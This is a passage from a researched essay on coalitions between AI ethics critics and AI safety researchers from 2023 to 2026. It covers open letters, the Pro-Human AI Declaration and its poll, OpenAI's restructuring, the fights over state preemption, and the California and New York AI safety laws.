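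The signatories of the 2023 pause letter described laboratories racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand or control. They asked whether people should automate every job and develop minds that might replace them, and wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Yet their proposal left much of the initiative with the companies. During the pause, laboratories would have written safety protocols with independent experts, for outside experts to audit. Policymakers would have set up regulators, tracked large concentrations of computing power and made developers liable for harm. The proposed pause did not cover AI systems already on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*.

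By early May, 27,565 people had signed. They included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the economist Daron Acemoglu; Elon Musk; and Häggström and Critch from the safety community. A few signatories were closer to the ethics critics, such as Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

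The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised the push for ever-larger language models. In a reply that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March, the four objected that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They listed the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and "the concentration of power in the hands of a few people".

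Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell accepted some of the 2023 pause letter, including its call for ways to mark synthetic media and its statement that unelected tech leaders should not make decisions about AI. But they didn't want academics to make those decisions either, because many academics depend on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as immigrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering violent content. They therefore disagreed with the letter's signatories about who should decide, though both groups opposed leaving the decisions to tech leaders.

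They also rejected the letter's description of AI as "powerful digital minds". The four saw chatbots as products, so they focused on what companies owe the people their products harm rather than on how to control a mind that might escape. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their systems produce. A pause in training would have done neither for the chatbots already in use.

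The reply's charge that the letter addressed none of the present harms was too strong. The letter's signatories had raised propaganda and job losses and called for liability for harm caused by AI, though they had not mentioned exploited workers or stolen data. The reply also treated a loss of control as imaginary, so it offered nothing to readers who thought it possible.

Mitchell's objection to the letter was more practical. She said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". The letter contained no test or compute limit. Reuters also reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Musk then started an AI laboratory, xAI, as the newspaper Dawn noted. A pause would have helped anyone trying to catch up with OpenAI, though Musk's motives are little evidence of those of the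 thousands of other signatories.

Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) recalled that Silicon Valley did not heed the 2023 call for a pause. The idea of slowing down returned in July 2026, when 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

### From extinction to superintelligence

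Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement, reproduced in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), the new statement had even less detail but did not call for a pause. It neither criticised any company nor demanded anything of one, so executives lost nothing by signing it.

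In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, published a joint letter proposing three US policies for "both present harms and emerging threats". On 22 October 2025, the institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific agreement that such AI can be developed safely and kept under control, and strong public support for developing it.

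The prohibition was a bolder demand than a six-month pause because it had no end date, but it was easier to defend because it left ordinary AI products and research alone. Russell argued that it only required adequate safety measures and was not really a ban. That description fits the condition about scientific consensus better than the one about public support, because the public could still refuse even if every scientist agreed that a company could build superintelligence safely. The ethics critics had made a similar request in 2023, when they wanted the people affected to have a say.

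The text does not specify who would measure public support, or whether a parliamentary vote, a referendum or an opinion poll would count. It also does not limit who could own superintelligence after the prohibition ended. If both conditions were met, one company or government could build it alone, and Davidson's worry about exclusive access would remain. The text mentions power only in an introductory paragraph, which lists "disempowerment" and the loss of civil liberties among the dangers but not corporate concentration.

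The signatories were an unusual group. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, described scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders signing together. Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed, as did Bengio, Hinton, Russell and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* counted more than 1,000 experts and public figures at the launch. Signatures reached almost 65,000 by the end of the month and 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

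The heads of the companies did not sign. Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted the absence of Altman, Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division since 2024. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, did not sign either.

The institute also published a poll in its announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Of the Americans it surveyed, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, restated the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that claim, because the 95% includes people who were unsure.

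### Who wrote the Pro-Human AI Declaration

For its next statement, which dealt more with power, the institute gathered a different kind of group. About 90 people, including church leaders, trade unionists, conservative academics and progressive organisers, met in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026 and ratified a text that participants had drafted in several workshops. The drafters included the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America, according to NBC News' *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. The institute's Emilia Javorsky said the organisers deliberately left out industry figures such as Altman and Musk, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

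The Future of Life Institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on 4 March 2026. It has 33 principles under five themes, although an AFP report carried by Dawn counted 34.

- "Keeping Humans in Charge" has seven principles. They include off-switches for powerful systems and the same prohibition on superintelligence as in the 2025 statement.
- "Avoiding Concentration of Power" has six.
- "Protecting the Human Experience" has seven, mostly about children and about chatbots that pose as people or encourage dependence.
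- "Human Agency and Liberty" has six, including rights over personal data and a refusal to grant AI legal personhood.
- "Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies" has seven, including criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases.

The institute alone signed the preamble, which warns of a "race to replace" people that would concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". The other signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, and some qualified their support. Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns on technology policy, wrote that the provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration before they could become policy. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, issued a separate statement, now published alongside *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It supports all five themes and adds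 what the unions found missing, above all collective bargaining and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. The unions also did not accept that AI adoption is inevitable, much as the "Stochastic Parrots" statement had not in 2023.

### The six principles on power

Three of the six principles are economic. Society must avoid AI monopolies that concentrate power and stifle innovation, the benefits of AI should reach people broadly, and AI companies should get neither exemptions from oversight nor government bailouts. A strict reading of the monopoly principle would cover little of today's industry. TSMC comes close to a monopoly in advanced chips, but no cloud company or frontier developer has one. The principle doesn't specify whether governments should break companies up, block mergers or build public alternatives. The ban on bailouts would protect taxpayers if the investment boom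 collapsed, but a state could still exempt a data centre from sales tax for fifty years.

Under the "Genuine Value Creation" principle, developers should solve real problems. This has little to do with power, though it does relate to AI ethics, whose critics have long accused companies of selling products that don't work.

The remaining two are about who decides. "Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions" requires that decisions about AI's role in work and civic life have democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". This goes further than the 2023 pause letter, whose signatories objected to decisions by tech leaders but did not mention decisions by governments. "Avoid Societal Lock-In" rules out AI development that would irreversibly limit people's control of their future. A safety researcher can read this as a rule against both permanent dictatorship and loss of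 control to machines, while an ethics critic can read it as a rule against irreversible public dependence on a few suppliers.

Several other principles in the Declaration address power more directly than some of these six. One bars AI companies from having undue influence over the rules that govern them, to prevent regulatory capture. Another requires AI to be free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests", which would cover the hidden loyalties that Forethought fears.

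### Who signed and who did not

The safety researchers who signed included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's work. MIRI's Nate Soares had signed the pause letter. Signatories from the ethics side included Whittaker and the two co-presidents of Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against corporate power. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed as organisations. Bengio, Russell and Acemoglu have signed all three of the Future of Life Institute's major statements.

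Whittaker's signature is the most interesting, because she has dismissed the fear of runaway AI and the Declaration contains a ban on superintelligence. She may not have changed her mind, since someone who thinks superintelligence is a marketing fantasy loses nothing by agreeing to prohibit it and gains allies for rules on liability and data. This is close to the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas proposed in 2021. But signatories endorse only the spirit of the text, so her signature does not show which principles she would spend time fighting for.

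As of April 2026, the signatories did not include the AI Now Institute, DAIR, Gebru or Bender. That doesn't prove they refused. But DAIR had published the 2023 reply, which attacked the Future of Life Institute as a "longtermist organization", and AI Now had been building its own coalition. In July 2025 it helped more than 90 organisations launch a *People's AI Action Plan* against the Trump administration's AI policy. According to AI Now's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation*, they included unions, environmental justice groups and consumer advocates. Unions were therefore working with both camps.

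The Declaration's website has since counted 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations, but these totals are a poor guide to its influence. The April list counts some organisations twice and includes a travel agent and a twelve-year-old boy. More surprisingly, Suleyman, who was not on the list in April, now appears at its head with Bengio, Bannon and Rice. He had not signed the statement on superintelligence, but he endorsed the spirit of the Declaration, which contains the same prohibition.

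| Statement | Words on power | Remedy | Leading safety signatories | Leading ethics signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No delegation to "unelected tech leaders" | Six-month pause, then audited protocols and new regulators | Bengio, Russell, Soares | Rotenberg |
| Reply to the letter, March 2023 | "Concentration of power in the hands of a few people" | Disclosure of data and designs, companies answerable for outputs | None | Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major, Mitchell |
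| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | A global priority, with no specific measure | Bengio, Hinton (also Altman and Hassabis) | None among the highlighted names |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | "Disempowerment", in the introduction only | Prohibition until scientists and the public agree | Bengio, Hinton, Russell | None among the highlighted names |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Six principles on concentrated power | The same prohibition, plus liability, oversight and limits on monopolies | Bengio, Russell, Bourgon | Whittaker, Public Citizen, unions |

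Company chiefs signed in large numbers only when the text did not address companies. The institute won over prominent ethics critics after it stopped seeking the laboratories' support and added power, workers and children to the text alongside superintelligence. It's impossible to tell from one case which of these changes mattered most. Public anger at AI companies had also grown in the meantime, and the institute had money to campaign on it. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states.

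### What the Declaration leaves out

The Declaration does not mention open weights, although Mozilla had organised a joint statement in favour of openness in 2023. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that in July 2026, four months after the Declaration, Nvidia got Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to back a letter supporting open weights. Signatories who favour openness and those who oppose it can both cite the Declaration's principles. Its aim of avoiding monopolies is a reason to let people download models and run them without the developer's permission. But it also requires powerful systems to have an off-switch for human operators, and it makes developers liable for inadequate safety controls. Both rules are hard to apply to a model that anyone can copy and alter.

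The Declaration has a similar gap in its treatment of government. It calls for an independent body to have "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override" before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that might be hard to control. Such a body would have great power, yet the Declaration also rejects government decree. These principles don't strictly conflict, because a parliament could create the body by law and a court could hear appeals. But the Declaration doesn't specify who would appoint the body's members, who could remove them, or whether it would be national or international. A president who controlled the appointments could stop every developer except a favoured one. Forethought's researchers and the ethics critics both have reason to care about these details.

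The declaration also omits each camp's central example of abused power. None of its 33 principles mentions discrimination, although many ethics critics study biased hiring, policing and welfare systems. The unions' separate statement does mention it. No principle covers armies or police forces that obey a single leader, which Forethought thinks would be the easiest way for a head of state to seize power. The only weapons the declaration mentions are weapons of mass destruction, which it says AI must not control. Discrimination may have been left out because conservatives and progressives found it harder to agree about race and policing than about children and chatbots, but the signatories have not published their reasons.

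### The poll behind the Declaration

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026 and published the results with the Declaration as *New Poll* (2026). Most questions asked respondents to choose between two opposing statements. On concentration, 69% preferred preventing AI monopolies and sharing the benefits broadly, while 16% preferred the statement that concentration is natural and that policy shouldn't punish size with "antitrust or forced sharing". On the broadest question, 80% chose a future in which people stay in charge of AI and companies are accountable, and 10% chose fast progress with few rules. The first option had the support of 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Trump's.

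The 53-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, even with the institute's reported margin of ±4.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of about 0.98/√1,004, or ±3.1 points, so the poll is only as precise as a random sample of about 435. This is probably because the institute gave some answers more weight, to match the electorate and to favor respondents who passed attention checks.

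The wording of the statements is a bigger weakness. The winning statement on power combines two ideas, so a voter who wants to share the benefits but has no view on monopolies would still choose it. The losing statement uses the words "punish" and "forced", which few people like. The broadest pair has the same problem, but worse. One side combines human control, protection for children, privacy and accountability, so a voter who wants to protect children but dislikes heavy regulation has no statement to choose.

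The institute also asked whether people agreed with single principles, and 72% agreed that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them. That is a cleaner question, but hardly anyone favours "undue" influence, and some respondents tend to agree with any statement in a survey. None of the published questions made voters choose between two of the Declaration's goals. The institute could have asked, for example, whether companies should publish their models so that no firm can monopolise them, or whether a public body should be able to forbid publication. The answers would have been more useful to legislators, and the question would probably have divided the signatories as well as the voters.

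## Coalitions over company structure and state AI laws

Between 2024 and 2026, people from both camps also pressed officials for the same decisions. This tests agreement more than a statement of principles does, because an attorney general has to approve particular terms and a legislator has to vote on a particular text. It is hard to know what a coalition achieved, since others usually wanted the same outcome for their own reasons.

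### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million from donors. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to attract investors, but capped their returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to end that control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

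State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and OpenAI's charity was incorporated in Delaware and held assets in California. The charity's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represented "all of humanity" in the matter, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

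In April 2025 more than 30 people and groups signed an open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), asking Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, to stop the plan. The safety researchers who signed included Hinton, Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. The youth campaign group Encode, formerly Encode Justice, also signed. Signatories from the ethics side included Margaret Mitchell, Marc Rotenberg and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of Big Tech. Two years earlier, Russell had signed the pause letter and Mitchell had helped write the reply attacking it.

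The signatories argued that the change would make OpenAI less accountable to the public. Under the existing structure, its directors owed the public a duty that an elected official could enforce in court. After the change, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they would usually want more profit. The signatories concluded that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who helped lead the campaign, told the Associated Press that he worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created" (*Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*).

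Earlier that month, another coalition had petitioned Bonta with different demands, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. It was made up of more than 50 Californian foundations, unions and civil rights groups, including the Teamsters' state council and Color of Change, a racial justice group. They wanted Bonta to halt the conversion, calculate the value of the nonprofit's assets, and move that value, perhaps $300 billion, to independent charities. A similar transfer took place in California in the 1990s, when the health insurer Blue Cross became a for-profit company and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

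The petitioners thus cared mainly about who got the money, while the letter's signatories cared about who controlled the technology. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* quoted Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, as saying the groups were not "wagging our fingers around the good or bad of AI". The two demands could conflict. If OpenAI had paid full price to leave nonprofit control, the petitioners would have got much of what they asked for, while the letter's signatories would have lost completely.

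### The terms the attorneys general secured

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI (2025) defended changing its structure as a way to pursue its mission against companies "focused on private gain". In late October, both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan. The comparison below draws on *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025), an assessment of the result by several organisers of the Not For Private Gain letter.

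| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Over management | None | Appoints and can remove directors, and can stop releases on safety grounds |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the investors' caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |
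| Attorneys general can intervene | Yes | Hardly at all | Over the nonprofit's powers and the agreed terms |

The strongest term of the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) lets the nonprofit's safety committee halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The agreement also requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, and the Attorney General may hire experts to examine such a change at the nonprofit's expense. Senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter. These arrangements give outsiders regular information about a frontier developer, which hardly any other rule in 2025 did.

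However, almost the same people sit on both boards. The agreements require only two nonprofit directors, including the head of the safety committee, to stay off the company's board, so most directors supervise themselves. Directors on both boards must attend annual training about their duties, but the company's compliance chief helps provide it. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. If the nonprofit voted its 26% against a removal, the removal would need about 90% of the other shares. The nonprofit's right to extra shares is a subtler problem, because the nonprofit may need to stop a product but now gains financially if the company grows quickly.

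The letter's organisers called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The Californian coalition, by then called EyesOnOpenAI, was angrier. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest", according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, and Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". The two camps were not neatly divided, since Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI and had signed the letter, also thought the safety committee needed more independence.

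### Did the coalitions change OpenAI's plan?

OpenAI attributed its reversal to "hearing from civic leaders" and to discussions with the attorneys general. This supports the coalitions' claim to have influenced the decision, although a company under investigation also has reason to sound responsive. Jennings opened her review in October 2024, six months before the petition and the letter, and her office says she and Bonta prompted the change. Elon Musk was also suing to block the conversion, and in February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which made a low valuation harder to defend.

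The coalitions probably strengthened a case that the attorneys general were already building. The final terms follow the letter more closely than the petition, since the nonprofit kept some control but its assets did not go to an independent charity. The letter may have influenced those terms, but the officials' legal duty to protect the charity's purpose also favored them. The campaign would be difficult to repeat elsewhere, because no other leading AI company began as a charity with a promise to humanity that an elected official could enforce.

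In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the agreement in light of evidence from Musk's trial against OpenAI, and to have an independent party value the nonprofit's assets before the company sold shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in July that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. It also reported that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. Jennings had hired the financial adviser Moelis to analyse the deal, but the announcement of her decision contains no valuation.

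The company's response affected both groups. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, ranging from the San Francisco Foundation and Ekō to Encode and the Future of Life Institute. Many of the subpoenas sought lists of everyone who had ever funded the recipients. OpenAI said it was looking for links to Musk or competitors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, some recipients saw the subpoenas as intimidation, partly because the requests covered private communications about a California AI safety bill. Companies have a right to seek evidence in a lawsuit, but having to search years of emails burdens a small charity even if it has done nothing wrong.

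### The fight over preemption

Federal preemption of state AI laws drew much broader opposition. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Ethics critics objected because states had written many of the rules on biased hiring tools, chatbots and fake images. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, testified against the ban, and the campaign group Demand Progress organised unions and civil rights organisations. Encode and the Future of Life Institute opposed it from the safety side, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who argued that AI was moving too fast for a ten-year freeze. Republican governors and state attorneys general of both parties defended their own powers.

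On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even the ban's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and could lose only three votes. The turning point came when Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a compromise with Cruz for a five-year ban because she thought it did too little to protect children and musicians. Tennessee had recently passed a law against AI imitations of singers' voices.

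The two camps probably helped by making the ban look dangerous for several reasons. But Blackburn's decision had more to do with children's safety, her state's music industry and conservative allies such as Steve Bannon than with algorithmic bias or loss of control.

Supporters of preemption then tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws they considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order also asked his advisers to draft a federal statute. The draft was to exempt state rules on child safety, the issue that had contributed most to the ban's defeat.

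The White House published its framework for such a statute in March 2026. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a bill to freeze state regulation for three years, so preemption now had sponsors from both parties. More than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject the bill, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). They included Public Citizen, the service workers' union SEIU and the Young People's Alliance, whose director had signed the letter about OpenAI. Demand Progress described the bill as giving Big Tech's chief executives "what they desire most". Congress had not passed a preemption law by early October 2026, but it fails to pass most bills, so this is weak evidence that the campaign worked.

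The groups called states "the only enforcers in the country" protecting the public from AI harms. This overstates their role, because federal consumer and anti-discrimination laws still apply to companies that use AI. The groups' better argument was that states had copied one another's laws, so they had not created the confusing patchwork that companies complained about.

Ethics critics and safety researchers could easily unite against federal preemption because they didn't have to agree on what the rules should be. Ethics critics could defend state laws on hiring while safety researchers defended state laws on catastrophic risks. A federal bill that required strict tests for frontier models but banned state discrimination laws would probably divide them. Some safety researchers would consider it a good compromise, since a model that escaped human control would not be confined to one state,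 but ethics critics would lose the rules they use most.

### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first major test of whether the camps could agree on a law they wanted. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut down the models they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. California's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

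Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported SB 1047, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored it together with Encode and Economic Security California, a group that campaigns on corporate power. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Ethics and open-source advocates split over SB 1047 for two reasons, the first of which was its subject. A tool's rejection of thousands of deaf applicants would not have counted as a critical harm under the bill, so it offered little to people who work on discrimination. Supporters such as the unions could reply that the bill would not prevent a separate law on discrimination, but a legislature has limited time and may consider AI dealt with after passing one prominent bill.

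The second was responsibility for copies, because developers of open-weight models might have feared lawsuits over what strangers did with their models. Wiener narrowed the bill so that the shutdown rule covered only copies the developer controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model became responsible for the result. Mozilla, Hugging Face (the model-sharing company where Mitchell works) and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, still raised concerns. Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would harm open-source developers and universities. Some investors in her start-up opposed the bill, but her worry about universities had also led her to call for public computing. Some opponents repeated the familiar warning that regulation entrenches large firms, though most of the large firms opposed this bill.

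Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost rather than by whether people used them in risky settings or for critical decisions. His reasoning is close to the ethics critics' view that a crude system can do serious harm, but that doesn't mean they caused the veto. The industry had lobbied hard against the bill, and prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it.

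### SB 53, whistleblowers and CalCompute

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who warn of danger. It also creates a group to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. Economic Security California and Encode sponsored this bill as well, and Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

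SB 1047 had included both whistleblower protection and CalCompute, and SB 53 contained only these two provisions when Wiener introduced it in early 2025. Over the summer he added the disclosure duties, following the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had appointed after the veto. Li, one of the best-known critics of SB 1047, was among the group's leaders.

Both camps had their own reasons to protect employees who speak out. Gebru's departure from Google after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper became the best-known example of a company punishing an ethics researcher, although Google said she had resigned. On the safety side, OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign unusually restrictive agreements not to criticise it. Protecting these employees also avoids the argument about which danger matters most, since an insider could in principle reveal either kind.

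SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it applies to concerns about catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53. It does not help a contractor in Kenya who labels violent images for an AI company, or an engineer who discovers that a hiring model rejects women, though general employment law may protect the engineer if the model's discrimination is illegal. SB 53 therefore adopted a principle that ethics critics had wanted, but applied it mostly to the problem that safety researchers worry about.

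CalCompute more directly addresses the ethics critics' complaint that universities depend on the companies, because researchers, including those working on safety, could use a public cluster to test models or build their own. But the group's first task is to write a report by January 2027, and the plan takes effect only if the legislature funds it. A cluster of 10,000 modern chips would greatly help Californian universities, but OpenAI was already using the equivalent of 1.7 million by the end of 2025. CalCompute could therefore make research more independent without much reducing the companies' lead.

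SB 53 passed mainly because Wiener dropped the provisions that had divided people over the first bill: its duty of care, shutdown rule and liability for disasters. That removed most of the open-source objections. CalCompute gave unions and universities something to support, but it seems unlikely to have changed Newsom's mind more than dropping those provisions did. The coalition plausibly kept attention on the issue after the veto and supplied a bill when Newsom wanted one he could sign.

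### Laws that the companies supported

New York followed a similar course. In June 2025, the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators change it, which they did in 2026. The final version drops the ban and resembles SB 53. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support while asking for a federal law.

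A law can be useful even if AI companies support it. If a developer publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, an attorney general can sue, which gives the public more protection than it had before. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials refuse permission for a model, limits how large a company can grow or gives workers a say over AI in their workplace. In early 2026, Anthropic was taking in about $1 million in revenue every 18 minutes. The laws require companies to disclose more about how they use their power but do little to reduce it.

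OpenAI's support for the RAISE Act also didn't protect Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the state assembly, when he ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), spent $5.7 million on advertising against him, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s Dark Money*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the super PAC's main donors. An affiliated nonprofit urged Congress to adopt the White House's preemption framework, which could have overridden the act. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations don't prove that OpenAI was insincere, but they do mean that legislators could not rely on a company's endorsement of a bill to keep its executives from funding campaigns against them.

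The money had an effect before anyone voted. In September 2026, advisers were privately telling Democratic candidates in competitive seats to avoid talking about AI regulation, according to Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'*. Company money also reached the other side in February, when Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A movement against concentrated corporate power has reason to be careful about relying on a frontier developer, even one whose position it prefers.

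### Demands on candidates in 2026

In October 2026 the campaigners turned directly to the midterm elections. Guardrails Action wrote to politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). On the same day, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that has rallied technology workers, announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three House candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Two were Republicans, and the third was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

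Guardrails Alliance was about to spend less than 1% of the $140 million that Leading the Future had raised. But technology workers gave the campaigners another source of pressure. Brockman had just withdrawn $25 million from Leading the Future, more than twenty times Guardrails Alliance's planned spending, after workers objected. The workers had this leverage because AI companies still needed them.

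Coalitions can threaten candidates more easily than they can agree on what candidates should promise. A candidate could commit to "safety regulations" by supporting a federal copy of SB 53, which OpenAI and Anthropic might welcome. An ethics critic would want limits on surveillance and automated decisions, and a safety researcher might want a power to stop dangerous training runs. More candidates will make a narrower promise, but it will do less about concentrated power.

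Many people who fight Big Tech don't accept the safety researchers' premise that AI could cause a catastrophe. Truthout described a movement against data centres, licence-plate cameras and "tech oligarchical power". It interviewed the writer Gil Durán, who argues that the government should control AI, since private companies would never have been allowed to sell nuclear bombs. The article objects that this argument requires believing the industry's "hype" about doomsday. Durán also worries about what a far-right president could do with such control. He and the safety researchers who fear an AI-enabled coup could agree on that danger, even if his critics on the left think AI is overrated.

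Campaigners may also lose senators like Blackburn if candidates come to see AI safeguards as a progressive cause. Progressive groups can press Democrats by threatening to support their primary opponents, but Republican votes defeated the 2025 ban on state laws, and conservatives signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration too. Guardrails Alliance has chosen targets from both parties, which suggests that it sees the risk.

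## The dispute over open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who uses the model and for what. Open weights divide both the AI ethics and AI safety communities, even among people who object to a few companies controlling AI. Some think publication is the best available remedy for concentrated power. Others fear that it permanently gives dangerous capabilities to anyone who wants them. Still others doubt that it weakens the large firms much, because people who run the models still need the firms' machines.

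### Publishing weights to spread power

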